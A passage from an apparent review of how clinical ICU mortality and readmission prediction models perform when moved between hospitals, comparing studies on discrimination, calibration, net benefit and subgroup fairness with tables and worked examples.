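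A small hospital might hope to combine its own few patients with a large public database. Bohlen and colleagues tested this with Dresden as the small hospital. They trained models on between 250 and 16,000 Dresden patients, once on these alone and once with 55,832 MIMIC-IV stays added, and tested both versions in Dresden. With very few local patients, the Boston data helped considerably. Beyond a certain number, the models trained only on Dresden patients predicted death better:

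| Model | Dresden patients needed | Approximate deaths among them |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 500 | 29 |
| EBM | 1,250 | 71 |
| Gradient boosting | 4,250 | 242 |

The Dresden data cover 20 years and average about 1,250 patients a year. At that rate, a hospital would collect enough patients for logistic regression in about five months, for the EBM in a year, and for gradient boosting in a little over three years. The results for length of stay and readmission were very similar.

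Extra data can make a model worse because the fitting procedure gives every patient equal weight. With 500 local patients, the Boston stays outnumber them by more than 100 to one, so the result is essentially a Boston model. A method that gave local patients more weight might make better use of the Boston data. The thresholds therefore apply to simply adding one dataset to another, and they come from a single pair of hospitals. They are also based on comparing each type of model only with itself. A hospital with 2,000 patients would be past the threshold for the EBM but not for gradient boosting, and Bohlen and colleagues suggest that it use the simpler type rather than add outside data to train the more complex one.

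### What the models learned at each hospital

Bohlen and colleagues also plotted how the predicted risk of death changed with each variable. This relationship can be read directly from a logistic regression or an EBM. For gradient boosting, they used SHAP values, which estimate how much each variable contributed to a given prediction.

Some measurements had nearly the same relationship with the risk of death in both hospitals. The EBM's predicted risk was lowest at a heart rate of 70 to 80 beats a minute and at a carbon dioxide pressure of around 40 mmHg, and it rose on either side. However, very low oxygen pressure in the blood went with a higher risk of death in Boston but had little connection with death in Dresden. Inhaled oxygen and albumin, as noted earlier, had opposite relationships with risk in the two hospitals.

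A hospital can use plots like these to spot possible problems in an imported model without having the original training data. But a difference between two models' plots doesn't show which model is wrong. For albumin, the Boston models matched the medical literature and the Dresden models contradicted it. A local model can be more accurate at its own hospital partly because it has learned such peculiarities, and it would lose that advantage if the hospital's records or patients changed.

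The plots don't explain why the complex models lost more accuracy. Logistic regression, the EBM and gradient boosting all learned the same directions of effect at a given hospital, including those that didn't hold at other hospitals. Bohlen and colleagues suggest that the complex models also learned subtler patterns specific to one hospital. This is plausible, since such patterns could involve combinations of variables, which plots of one variable at a time don't show, but they did not identify any such pattern.

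### When the simple model transfers worst

Uddin and colleagues found the opposite for logistic regression when they applied their Boston models to eICU. Their own model is a neural network that treats each stay as a graph, with lines connecting the patient to every variable staff measured.

| Model | Boston, 2008–2016 | Boston, 2020–2022 | eICU | Loss from Boston 2008–2016 to eICU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
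| Gradient boosting | 0.890 | 0.903 | 0.819 | 0.071 |
| Graph network, revised version | 0.878 | 0.896 | 0.809 | 0.069 |
| Graph network, earlier version | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.699 | 0.121 |
| Logistic regression | 0.870 | 0.887 | 0.729 | 0.141 |

In Boston, logistic regression was within about 0.02 of gradient boosting, but in eICU it was 0.090 behind. The number of inputs may explain this larger gap. The regression in the Dresden comparison used 28 averages or slightly more, while this one used 254 inputs, including how often staff had measured each variable and markers for missing values. A regression adds a contribution from every input, so many small differences between hospitals can add up to a large error. Staff at the two sources did measure different things, with INR, a test of blood clotting, measured in 92% of the Boston stays and 50% of the eICU stays, and lactate in 68% and 36%.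 Pike's results for logistic regression, described earlier, fit this explanation. A model with a simple formula can therefore still transfer poorly if it depends on hundreds of inputs.

The earlier version of the graph network put all variables on a common scale without labelling them, so it could tell a heart rate from an oxygen saturation only by the size of the numbers. The revised version labelled each variable and scaled it separately. This raised the AUROC by 0.058 in the Boston test from the training years and by 0.110 in eICU, so the Boston test alone would have shown only about half of the improvement. Uddin and colleagues think that guessing a variable's identity from its values becomes unreliable when those values shift between hospitals, although they did not test this explanation.

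Results also varied between hospitals within eICU. In the 115 hospitals with at least 100 stays and 10 deaths, the median AUROC of the revised network was 0.824, and the middle half of hospitals ranged from 0.776 to 0.858. Much of this spread could be chance, because at a hospital with 10 deaths and 90 survivors, the 95% margin of error around an AUROC of 0.82 is about 0.16 either way. The other 90 hospitals had too few stays or deaths for an estimate, so the results are least informative about the small hospitals that are most likely to need a model trained elsewhere.

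### A model from Seoul and a score that nobody retrained

A fall in AUROC is hard to interpret without a comparison, as an earlier study from March 2024 shows. In *Real-time machine learning model to predict short-term mortality in critically ill patients*, Lim, Gim and colleagues (2024) trained a model at Seoul National University Hospital to predict death within the next 24 hours from age, nine vital signs, 16 laboratory results and three measures of elapsed time, such as the time since the last vital sign measurement. They tested it on later patients in Seoul and on three foreign databases. They also tested the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which gives fixed points for vital signs, alertness and use of extra oxygen, on the same patients.

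| Test data | Seoul model | NEWS | Lead of the Seoul model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul | 0.964 | 0.866 | 0.098 |
| MIMIC-III | 0.890 | 0.746 | 0.144 |
| eICU | 0.886 | 0.798 | 0.088 |
| Amsterdam | 0.870 | 0.819 | 0.051 |

The Seoul model's AUROC fell by 0.074 to 0.094 abroad. The AUROC of NEWS, which was not fitted to patients in Seoul, also fell, by 0.047 to 0.120. NEWS assigns points the same way everywhere, so its fall must come from differences in the patients or their records. Some of the model's fall probably has the same cause, and even a correct model has a lower AUROC when patients' risks are more alike. The model's lead over NEWS grew in Boston but shrank by about half in Amsterdam. That smaller lead is better evidence than the fall in AUROC alone that something the model had learned in Seoul did not apply there.

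Lim and colleagues conclude that the model's performance held up reliably across countries. Its AUROCs were high, at 0.87 or more, but high values were easier to reach because the test included only the last 24 hours of life for patients who died. It left out their earlier days in the ICU, when a patient may already look very ill but has more than a day to live, so an alarm would count as false.

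Alarms also increased much more than the change in AUROC suggests. In Seoul, the model raised 2.3 alarms per bed per day when set to detect 89% of the periods before a death. At the same sensitivity, the rate more than doubled in MIMIC-III, tripled in Amsterdam and quadrupled in eICU. Lim and colleagues consider this acceptable because the rate remained below 10 alarms per bed per day and below the rate for NEWS, but nurses who expected the Seoul rate might disagree.

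### Good results compared with a local model

Two papers from 2025 report that their models transfer well. In *Development and external validation of a multimodal artificial intelligence mortality prediction model*, Mamandipoor, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on Boston patients to predict death in hospital, using data from the first 24 hours in the ICU. Its inputs include drugs, ventilator settings, chronic illnesses and existing severity scores. The AUROC was 0.92 in Boston, 0.89 in the Bern database HiRID and 0.87 in eICU. At eight eICU hospitals tested separately, it ranged from 0.84 to 0.92.

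These losses of 0.03 and 0.05 are among the smallest in recent work, but the timing of deaths may have reduced them. In MIMIC-IV, the model's AUROC was 0.96 for deaths in the first day after the prediction, 0.91 for deaths in the rest of the first week, and 0.88 for later deaths. Half of the deaths in the Bern data came within 62 hours of admission, compared with 114 hours in MIMIC-III. A test set with more early deaths is easier to predict, which could hide part of a loss in accuracy. The paper gives the same median and quartiles for time to death in eICU as in Bern, so one set of figures may be a copying error.

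The main article by Mamandipoor and colleagues has no model trained in Bern or on eICU for comparison. *Development and Validation of a Dynamic Real-Time Risk Prediction Model* (2025) allows this comparison because it trains the same kind of neural network on MIMIC-IV, which comes from Boston, and on eICU, then tests each model on the other database. One version of the network predicts death in hospital from the first 12 hours of data, and another, which updates regularly, predicts death within the next 24 hours. For death in hospital, the Boston model had an AUROC of 0.813 in eICU, and the eICU model had an AUROC of 0.761 in Boston. The abstract describes these figures as "confirming generalizability".

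Whether they are good depends on what a local model could do with the same patients. The gap between an imported and a local model is related to the fall from the source hospital as follows:

gap to local model = fall from source + (AUROC of local model at target − AUROC of imported model at source)

When patients are easier to rank at the target hospital, the term in brackets is positive and the fall understates how much the hospital loses by importing the model. The table applies this to the exchanged models and to the EBM from the Dresden comparison. The text of that paper doesn't give the transferred EBM's exact AUROC, but the smallest loss of any model sets an upper limit on it.

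| Outcome and transfer | At source | Imported, at target | Local, at target | Fall from source | Gap to local model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, Boston to eICU | 0.888 | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.075 | 0.058 |
| Death in hospital, eICU to Boston | 0.871 | 0.761 | 0.888 | 0.110 | 0.127 |
| Death within 24 hours, Boston to eICU | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Death within 24 hours, eICU to Boston | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
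| Death in the ICU, Boston to Dresden | 0.876 | at most 0.815 | 0.893 | at least 0.061 | at least 0.078 |
| Death in the ICU, Dresden to Boston | 0.893 | at most 0.828 | 0.876 | at least 0.065 | at least 0.048 |

For death within 24 hours, the eICU model had the smallest fall in the table, 0.04, but in Boston it was still 0.07 worse than a model trained there. The Boston model fell slightly more when tested on eICU data, but came within 0.02 of the model trained on that data. Comparing only the falls would therefore rank the two transfers in the wrong order.

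The gaps for death in hospital may be somewhat too large, because the exchanged models could use only the 34 changing variables that both databases define in the same way, while the local models used all the variables in their own database. The figures for death within 24 hours are probably a fairer comparison. The local values that the developers report alongside the exchange, 0.90 and 0.87, are lower than the 0.936 and 0.919 reported for the full set of variables, which suggests that these local models were also limited to the shared variables.

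A model trained on tens of thousands of local stays is also a demanding standard for an imported model. Rockenschaub and colleagues describe it as a possibly overfitted upper limit. A hospital with 300 past patients couldn't build one, so its realistic alternatives are a small local model or an established severity score, and imported models usually predict better than the scores. On the 48,184 eICU stays that had an APACHE IVa prediction, Uddin and colleagues averaged five trained copies of their network and got an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.788 for APACHE IVa. The network had twice as many hours of data, but APACHE IVa also used diagnoses. The network did at least as well as APACHE IVa in 74% of the 115 hospitals with enough data. APACHE IVa ranked patients better in the other 26%, although some of these reversals could be due to chance because many of the hospitals had so few deaths.

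## Are the predicted risks still right, and for which patients?

A model can rank patients well at a new hospital and still give nearly all of them the wrong risk. The neural network that Uddin and colleagues trained in Boston is an extreme case. Its AUROC on eICU patients was 0.809, but its raw risks were far too high because it was trained on balanced batches. Its Brier score, which measures squared error (lower is better), was 0.174, whereas giving every patient the average risk of 11.9% would have scored 0.105.

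The developers then corrected the risks with an adjustment fitted on Boston patients, which lowered the Brier score in eICU to 0.088. In Boston, the corrected risks were well calibrated even for patients admitted up to six years after the training period, with a calibration intercept within 0.05 of 0 and a slope between 0.90 and 0.98. In eICU, the intercept was −0.08, so the total number of predicted deaths was nearly right, but the slope was only 0.72. If predictions near the average of 12% were correct, a patient with a predicted risk of 50% had an actual risk of about 36%, and one with a predicted risk of 3% had an actual risk of about 4.5%.

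Gradient boosting had a slightly higher AUROC in eICU (0.819), but its calibration intercept was −0.40 and its slope was 0.84. Overall, the true odds of death were about two-thirds of the odds it predicted. Choosing by AUROC alone would have favored the model whose predicted total number of deaths was further off.

### When a threshold triggers an action

Suppose a hospital calls a senior doctor to every patient whose predicted risk of death is above 20%. It has 1,000 patients of three kinds, and it could import a model that predicts triple each patient's true odds of death or one that predicts a third of those odds.

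| True risk | Patients | Deaths | Predicted risk, odds tripled | Predicted risk, odds divided by three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 600 | 24 | 11% | 1% |
| 12% | 300 | 36 | 29% | 4% |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 67% | 18% |

If the predicted risks are correct, the hospital makes 100 calls, 40 of them for patients who will die. If the predicted odds are tripled, it makes 400 calls, 324 of them for patients who will survive. If the predicted odds are divided by three, it makes no calls. The AUROC is 0.75 in all three cases. A factor of three is realistic, since the odds of dying in the ICU differed by a factor of 3.2 between the Amsterdam and eICU patients described earlier.

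Analysts can put a value on such errors with a measure called net benefit:

net benefit = true alarms / patients − (false alarms / patients) × t / (1 − t)

Here t is the threshold. Someone who acts at a 20% risk accepts four false alarms for each true one, so each false alarm counts a quarter as much as a true one. The correct risks have a net benefit of 0.025. The model that underestimates risk has a net benefit of 0, the same as having no model. The model that overestimates risk has −0.005, so the hospital would do better without it.

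In eICU, Uddin and colleagues' network had a slightly higher net benefit than gradient boosting at thresholds above 15%. When the developers averaged five trained copies of each model, both had the same AUROC, 0.825, on the stays with an APACHE prediction, so the difference in net benefit probably comes from calibration.

A hospital can avoid the problem by flagging a fixed share of patients, because this depends only on their ranking. When the developers flagged the 10% of patients with the highest predicted risk, between 62% and 67% of those flagged in Boston died, compared with 48% in eICU. Of every 1,000 eICU patients, the model would flag 100, of whom 48 would die, and miss another 71 deaths. Another drawback is that the hospital flags the same number of patients whether its unit is full of very sick people or mostly holds people recovering from routine surgery.

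Some uses of a model depend on the predicted risk itself, and knowing where a patient ranks among others doesn't help. For example, a family told that a patient has a 60% risk of death needs that figure to be accurate. *KAISEN* (2026), which proposes a method for auditing clinical risk models, prioritizes calibration for predictions of death in hospital, because ICU teams use these to allocate resources, decide whether to escalate care and talk with families about the goals of treatment. For sepsis alarms, it prioritizes the share of missed cases at a fixed alarm rate.

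### Models passed among ten hospitals

In 2022, Singh and colleagues measured how calibration changes when a model trained at one hospital is used at another. From a dataset of 70,126 stays in 179 eICU hospitals, they chose the ten hospitals with the most stays and drew 1,631 stays from each, the number available at the smallest. They trained a logistic regression on 90% of each hospital's sample, tested it at the other hospitals, and repeated the procedure on 100 random subsamples. They also pooled all hospitals into four US regions and tested models trained in one region on the others, using 5,000 stays from each region.

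The table gives medians, with the range of the middle half of results in brackets. The last two rows don't show which racial group did worse.

| | Between hospitals | Between regions |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC at the target | 0.801 (0.778 to 0.832) | 0.804 (0.795 to 0.813) |
| Change in AUROC from the source | −0.018 (−0.065 to 0.032) | −0.001 (−0.017 to 0.016) |
| Calibration slope at the target | 0.853 (0.725 to 0.983) | 0.968 (0.904 to 1.018) |
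| Change in slope from the source | −0.074 (−0.279 to 0.121) | −0.008 (−0.081 to 0.075) |
| Difference in share of deaths missed between racial groups | 0.093 (0.046 to 0.168) | 0.040 (0.018 to 0.074) |
| Difference in slope between racial groups | 0.159 (0.076 to 0.293) | 0.104 (0.050 to 0.167) |

The median loss of AUROC when a model is used at another hospital is small, about the same as the 0.02 that SAPS II lost in its original validation. Models from some hospitals lost much more. Those from the largest of the ten, which had an unusually low death rate, lost a median of 0.087 in AUROC and 0.312 in calibration slope when used elsewhere.

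Only part of the shortfall in slope comes from changing hospitals. Each model was trained on fewer than 1,500 stays, with perhaps 90 deaths, and a sample that small leads to overfitting and a slope below 1 even at the training hospital. The median slope at new hospitals was 0.147 below the ideal, and the median change between the training hospital and the new one was 0.074. Subtracting medians is inexact, but roughly half of the shortfall was probably already present at the training hospital.

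In the regional results, pooling appears to have removed the loss of AUROC and brought the slope close to 1. But the regional models had three times as many training patients, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from mixing hospitals and how much from having more data. The regional test is also easier, because a model that predicts too many deaths at one hospital and too few at another can look well calibrated across the region.

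Singh and colleagues found significant differences between the patients of every pair of hospitals. They used the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar patients are to others from their own hospital with how similar they are to patients from another hospital. If the two populations are the same, the two similarities should match except for chance. The test also found significant differences between every pair of regions, even though models trained in one region lost almost no accuracy in another. With thousands of patients, a test like this detects differences far too small to hurt a model, and it doesn't distinguish variables the model relies on from those it barely uses. That would help explain why the size of the shift predicted the loss of accuracy so poorly.

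### Established scores in new countries

Severity scores have the same weakness. Tohyama, McCoy and colleagues tested several on patients in a Japanese ICU registry from 2015 to 2022 (*Mortality Prediction Performance Under Geographical, Temporal, and COVID-19 Pandemic Dataset Shift*, 2025). One was GOSSIS-1, built from more than 200,000 eICU admissions and more than 60,000 in Australia and New Zealand, according to *Raising awareness of potential biases in medical machine learning*. Another was the Japan Risk of Death (JROD), a model calibrated to Japanese patients.

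| Score | AUROC in Japan | SMR | Deaths predicted for every 100 that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| APACHE III | 0.908 | 0.46 | 217 |
| GOSSIS-1 | 0.908 | 0.89 | 112 |
| JROD | 0.910 | 0.97 | 103 |

APACHE II, which is even older, had an SMR of 0.39. The three scores in the table rank patients almost equally well, but a manager using APACHE III would conclude that Japanese ICUs prevent more than half of the expected deaths, while one using JROD would conclude that they are about average. JROD shows that local calibration can bring predicted deaths close to actual deaths while hardly changing how patients are ranked. But a score fitted to Japanese patients will have an SMR near 1 however good or bad Japanese care is, so it can be used to compare Japanese units with each other but not with units abroad.

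GOSSIS-1 had an SMR of 0.99 in the countries that supplied its data, so either it is somewhat less well calibrated in Japan or Japanese patients do better than similar patients elsewhere. Tohyama and colleagues also found poorer calibration for neurological conditions and trauma, so a trauma centre can't rely on the overall figure for Japan.

GOSSIS-1's calibration was stable from 2015 to 2019, then worsened across most types of illness in 2020, and by more than APACHE III's. Tohyama and colleagues suggest that strain on a health system can disturb the calibration of a complex model. But APACHE III was already predicting twice as many deaths as occurred, so its calibration had less room to worsen.

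Other studies also find that models' ranking of patients holds up better than their calibration. *External Validation of Mortality Prediction Models for Critical Illness* (2023) set out to test 43 published models on two groups of 1,075 and 2,901 critically ill patients, and reports preserved ranking but poor calibration. *Evaluation of the SMS-ICU score for multicontinental use* (2026) found that a score needing only a few variables ranked patients acceptably in many national registries, but that its calibration varied too much for most international uses. *The case for an international severity of illness scoring system* argues for an international score but acknowledges that it would probably do worse in any one country than the score already calibrated there.

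### How registries refit the scores

The Dutch ICU registry deals with drift by adjusting APACHE IV to its own patients. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as 'in control'*, which covers 2013 to 2023, uses a logistic regression with the original prediction as its input:

log-odds of death = a + b × (log-odds predicted by APACHE IV)

Both a and b can change with the calendar year, and patients who had coronary bypass surgery get their own equation. If each year has its own a and b, the predicted deaths across the registry will match the actual deaths in every year. An ICU's SMR then shows how the ICU compares with the Dutch average for that year, but not whether Dutch intensive care is improving, because if all units halved their deaths, their SMRs would stay the same.

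Adjusting a score to a region doesn't always help. Researchers developed SAPS 3, a successor to SAPS II, from data on 16,784 patients in 35 countries. Published in 2005, it has a standard equation and others customised for parts of the world. *Contemporary validation of a SAPS 3 customized version* reports that, among 48,818 patients admitted to Brazilian units in 2013, the standard equation was well calibrated but the one customised for Central and South America predicted too many deaths. Hospitals within a large region can differ as much from one another as from hospitals elsewhere, and customised equations also go out of date.

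*External Validation of the Simplified Acute Physiology Score-3* (López-Marquez, Álvarez-Maldonado and Cerón-Díaz, 2026) reported 1,211 deaths among 5,033 patients admitted to an intensive care unit in Mexico between 2009 and 2024. SAPS 3 had predicted 1,560 deaths, giving an SMR of 0.78. A single ratio for the whole period can't show whether the score was inaccurate from the start or became inaccurate over time.

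A model can look miscalibrated if it is tested against an outcome it wasn't built to predict. *Using the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Common Data Model* compares ICUs in the Dutch registry with those in a network of Asian and African registries that don't routinely have data on deaths in hospital. It therefore calculates the standardized mortality ratio (SMR) by dividing deaths in the ICU by the hospital deaths that APACHE II predicts, citing earlier evidence that the score works well enough for this purpose. But if 40% of hospital deaths occurred after the patient left the ICU, as in eICU, a perfectly calibrated model would have an SMR of 0.6.

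### Errors in different groups of patients

A model can also be right on average for a hospital and wrong for some of its patients. Singh and colleagues compared African American, Hispanic and Asian patients, taken together, with all others, using models that did not include race as an input. They counted a death as missed if the patient's predicted risk was below the target hospital's death rate. When models were used at a hospital other than the one where they were trained, the median difference between the two groups in the share of deaths missed was 0.093, or about nine per 100 deaths. The group with the larger share of missed deaths varied from one pair of hospitals to the next.

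Two groups can differ in missed deaths even when the predicted risks are right. For example, if 60 patients die in each of two groups of 1,000, the threshold is 6% for both. In the first group, 900 patients have a 2% risk and 100 have a 42% risk. In the second, 900 have a 4% risk and 100 have a 24% risk. A model that gives every patient the correct risk misses 18 of the 60 deaths in the first group and 36 in the second. More deaths come without warning in the second group, but recalibration can't help because the risks are already correct. The model needs inputs that better identify the patients who will die.

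Chance also explains much of the difference. If a hospital's test patients include 100 deaths, 25 of them in the smaller group, and the model's true miss rate is 30% in both groups, chance alone would produce a median difference of about 0.07. The regional tests used about three times as many patients, which would reduce the difference expected from chance to about 0.04. Singh and colleagues found a difference of 0.040. They conclude that pooling hospitals does not remove the disparities, but their figures are also compatible with there having been little disparity before pooling.

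Models moved to the West missed more deaths among minority patients, by 6.4 percentage points if they came from the Midwest (95% interval −7.7 to 17.4) and by 8.1 if they came from the Northeast (−3.8 to 19.7). Both intervals include zero. A separate test of the averages gave a p-value of 0.00001, but it appears to treat the 100 subsamples as independent even though they share many patients, which would make the result look far more certain than it is.

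The researchers looked for causes by adding the hospital and the patient's race to the clinical variables and running Fast Causal Inference. This algorithm checks which pairs of variables remain related when others are held constant, then draws a graph of the remaining direct links. It allows for unrecorded causes, but assumes that the statistical tests are reliable and that causal effects don't cancel each other out. Analyses of this kind usually also assume that the hospital affects the patient's measurements and not the reverse. That assumption is wrong where small hospitals send their sickest patients to large ones.

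In the resulting graph, race was directly linked to four of the six vital signs, four of the six laboratory tests and planned surgery. Four of these nine variables were also directly linked to the hospital. Singh and colleagues infer that clinical differences between racial groups vary from one hospital to another, so what a model learns about these groups at one hospital may not apply at another. In their view, race may stand in for unequal access to specialised care, or for differences in how well staff measure blood pressure, rather than for biology. The graph can guide further investigation, but it doesn't measure how much any of these links contributes to missed deaths.

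### Adding other hospitals' patients

When one hospital has too few patients from a group, model developers can add data from other hospitals. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested this with 12 eICU hospitals. They trained models on 1,000 patients from a target hospital, added 1,000 from another, and measured the change in accuracy, meaning the share of patients classified correctly. At one hospital, adding data from any other hospital improved accuracy for Black and White patients but nearly always reduced it for patients recorded as "Other".

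The researchers looked for a rule that would identify in advance which hospitals' data would help. The number of patients from the group, their share of the added data, and their similarity to the target hospital's patients did not predict the effect. Accuracy did improve when the added data brought the share of a group that the model flagged closer to the share that had the outcome. This is partly arithmetic, because a model that flags 5% of a group in which 15% die must get at least 10% of the group wrong.

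They also recalibrated each model on 200 held-out patients from the same mix of hospitals as its training data. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best and the worst hospital to add.

| Group | Best, without recalibration | Best, with it | Worst, without recalibration | Worst, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +4.2 | +3.4 | −4.1 | −5.9 |
| Other | +6.1 | +8.7 | −3.4 | −13.0 |
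| White | +2.3 | +2.8 | −3.4 | +1.2 |

Tan and colleagues write that combining the two methods gives better worst-case results, but their figures support this only for White patients. At nearly all of these hospitals, most of the 200 patients would have been White, so a correction fitted to them may not work for other patients.

The smallest groups are too small for firm conclusions. In a second experiment, on deaths in the Boston data, the researchers treated each type of admission as a separate hospital. Adding emergency patients lowered accuracy for Black patients with urgent admissions by 4.2 percentage points, the largest change in any group. That group had only 17 patients, so the change amounts to less than one patient.

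Dividing patients into smaller groups makes this worse, but broad groups can hide errors. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) compared several methods for making mortality models fairer in MIMIC-IV, examining ethnicity, gender and insurance both separately and in combination. Results for a single attribute hid different error rates in the combined groups, including some of the larger ones. A method could also score well on accuracy but poorly on false alarms.

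Which error does more harm depends on how the hospital uses the prediction. *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* cites a study of 166,751 ICU patients in which APACHE IVa and two other scores predicted too many deaths among Black and Hispanic patients. If a senior doctor sees patients with a high predicted risk, those patients get extra attention. If a hospital runs short of ventilators and gives them to the patients most likely to survive, as under some emergency plans, the same error gives Black and Hispanic patients lower priority.

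To check calibration for one group of patients, a hospital needs records of enough deaths in that group. Debray and colleagues cite a recommendation of at least 100 deaths and 100 survivors, and warn that even larger samples can give imprecise results. If a unit treats 1,000 patients a year and 10% of them die, a group that makes up a fifth of its patients would have about 20 deaths a year. The unit would need about five years to record 100 deaths in that group, and by then its oldest records might no longer reflect how it treats patients.

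## Do models of ICU readmission transfer better?

Doctors in an ICU decide every day which patients are well enough for an ordinary ward. A patient who leaves too early may get worse where fewer staff are watching, but keeping patients longer than necessary occupies beds that others may need. Readmission models are meant to help with this decision by estimating the chance that a patient will return to the ICU (or, in many versions, return or die) within a set number of days. They use data recorded up to the end of the ICU stay.

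Bohlen and colleagues called readmission the most consistently transferable of their three outcomes, although their readmission models were weak even at the hospitals where they were trained. More accurate models would test that claim better, but few have been tried at a second hospital. *Deep learning models for ICU readmission prediction* (2025), a review of 49 models from 24 studies, found that researchers rarely validated them externally.

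### What counts as a readmission

A readmission depends on the hospital's decisions as well as the patient's condition. Suppose two patients on a ward develop the same breathing trouble. One goes back to the ICU because a bed is free, and the other stays on the ward because the ICU is full. Only the first counts as a readmission, so a model trained where beds are plentiful will predict too many readmissions where they are scarce. *AI-Driven Predictions of Readmission and Mortality for Improved Discharge Decisions* (2026) lists bed occupancy, night or weekend discharges, and the availability of step-down units among the influences on readmission that its two databases don't fully record.

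The readmission rate also depends on the time window. *The epidemiology of ICU readmissions across ten health systems* (2025) covers 185,241 admissions in MIMIC-IV and 19 hospitals of the CLIF consortium. Unplanned readmissions followed 1.9% of discharges within 24 hours, 3.4% within 48 hours and 4.5% within 72 hours. Over the whole hospital stay, the readmission rate was 8.6%. Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) report in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* that published models use windows from 48 hours to 30 days.

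Researchers also disagree about which moves to count:

- **Step-down units.** de Hond, Kant and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Readmission or Death After Discharge From the ICU*, left out 2,198 discharges to a step-down unit because monitoring there is comparable to that in an ICU. Hegselmann and colleagues counted a return to such a unit as a readmission.
- **Planned returns.** A patient may go back to the ICU after a second operation that was scheduled all along. de Hond and colleagues treated this as one continuous stay, while Hegselmann and colleagues could not separate planned returns from the rest.
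- **Limits on care.** A patient who has declined further intensive care may die on the ward without anyone having discharged them too early. Most studies try to exclude these patients, but the 2026 study could not identify do-not-resuscitate orders in MIMIC-IV and kept them in.

### Death and readmission in the same hospitals

In an early study, *Readmissions and Death after ICU Discharge* (Badawi and Breslow, 2012), readmission was much harder to predict than death. The study used data on 704,963 patients from 219 US hospitals, with stays from 2007 to 2011, from the research database of the Philips telehealth programme. The public eICU database is a sample of later stays from the same programme. Badawi and Breslow built one logistic regression for death within 48 hours of leaving the ICU, which had an AUROC of 0.92, and another for readmission within the same period, which had an AUROC of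 0.71.

Both models used the same records, so the quality of the data can't explain much of the gap. Badawi and Breslow suggest that subjective decisions affect deaths less than readmissions, and that the criteria for readmission probably varied among the hospitals. In support of this, patients discharged to step-down units had 36% lower odds of readmission but 31% higher odds of death than patients on ordinary wards with the same predicted risk. A hospital that opens a step-down unit could therefore have fewer readmissions without its patients being any healthier.

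An AUROC of 0.71 is not much help in predicting a rare event. When the model flagged patients with a predicted readmission risk of at least 5%, it caught 30% of those who were readmitted, and only about 7% of the flagged patients were readmitted. The researchers split patients at random rather than by hospital, so these results come from the hospitals that supplied the training data and show performance before any loss from transfer.

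### Pacmed Critical in Leiden

Pacmed Critical is a commercial gradient boosting model that estimates the risk of readmission or death within seven days of leaving the ICU. Its developers trained it at Amsterdam UMC, a Dutch academic hospital, where its AUROC was 0.78. In 2023, de Hond and colleagues reported a test of the model at the academic hospital in Leiden, about 40 kilometres away. Patients at the two hospitals were similar in age and sex, and about 70% at each had received drugs to support their circulation.

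The Amsterdam model had an AUROC of 0.72 (95% interval 0.67 to 0.76) on Leiden patients from 2018 and 2019. The researchers then used the same methods to train new models on Leiden data. A model trained only on patients from 2011 to 2015 reached 0.79 on the same test patients, as did models trained on more recent data. The imported model's AUROC in Leiden was therefore 0.07 lower than a local model's and 0.06 lower than its own in Amsterdam.

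Differences between the records may explain some of this. The hospitals used different record systems, and the researchers had to match the inputs one by one. Staff recorded the Glasgow Coma Scale at different rates, and median troponin T, a marker of heart damage, differed. Some inputs were incomplete for certain years. The Leiden models also had new inputs, including the patient's medical specialty and more measures of severity. Part of their advantage may come from this extra information rather than from learning local patterns, but the study doesn't separate the two.

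The researchers recalibrated the Amsterdam model's risks to Leiden, then calculated net benefit to see what the difference would mean for patients. A true alarm here is a flagged patient who would return to intensive care or die, and a false alarm is one who would have done neither.

| Risk threshold | False alarms accepted for each true one | Net benefit, Amsterdam model | Net benefit, Leiden model |
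|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | about 0.03 | 0.035 |
| 10% | 9 | about 0.01 | 0.015 |
| 20% | 4 | about 0.002 | 0.005 |

At the 10% threshold, the local model's advantage is equivalent to finding five more true cases per 1,000 discharges with no extra false alarms. De Hond and colleagues describe net benefit as a reduction in readmissions and deaths, but this assumes that keeping a flagged patient in the ICU always prevents the event, and some of these patients would get worse anyway.

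The Leiden model's accuracy also varied by specialty. Its AUROC was 0.79 for surgical patients, who made up about 80% of admissions, and 0.62 for internal medicine patients, with a wide interval of 0.44 to 0.79. At a hospital with mostly medical patients, the model's AUROC could be much lower than the overall figure.

### Three Dutch hospitals and a pooled model

Retraining at every hospital is slow and expensive, so Dam, de Bruin and colleagues tested whether one version of Pacmed Critical could work at several hospitals (*ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, 2025). They had data on 44,837 patients: 15,328 from Amsterdam UMC, 19,417 from OLVG, a large teaching hospital also in Amsterdam, and 10,092 from Maasstad, a teaching hospital in Rotterdam. Several of the researchers worked for Pacmed, and Amsterdam UMC is entitled to royalties from the company.

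The researchers kept 52 inputs that all three hospitals could supply and removed counts of measurements. They trained a model at each hospital and a pooled model on data from OLVG and Maasstad. The table gives the AUROC of each model on test patients from each hospital.

| Test hospital | Maasstad model | OLVG model | Pooled model | Amsterdam UMC model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maasstad | 0.709 | 0.705 | 0.709 | 0.692 |
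| OLVG | 0.689 | 0.740 | 0.740 | 0.710 |
| Amsterdam UMC | 0.697 | 0.705 | 0.711 | 0.765 |

Only the last row tests the pooled model at a new hospital, where it did slightly better than either single-hospital model but was still 0.054 behind the local one. Transfer to Maasstad went much better, with the OLVG model only 0.004 behind the local model, perhaps because OLVG's patients included most of the kinds that Maasstad treats.

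### Why cardiac surgery patients explain much of the gap

Maasstad performs no heart surgery, while cardiac surgery patients made up 60% of the test patients at OLVG and 47% at Amsterdam UMC. When Dam and colleagues analyzed Amsterdam UMC's cardiac surgery patients separately from its other patients, most of the gap between the pooled and local models disappeared. The pooled model's AUROC was about 0.015 lower than the local model's in both groups (0.759 versus 0.773 for cardiac surgery patients and 0.666 versus 0.681 for the others).

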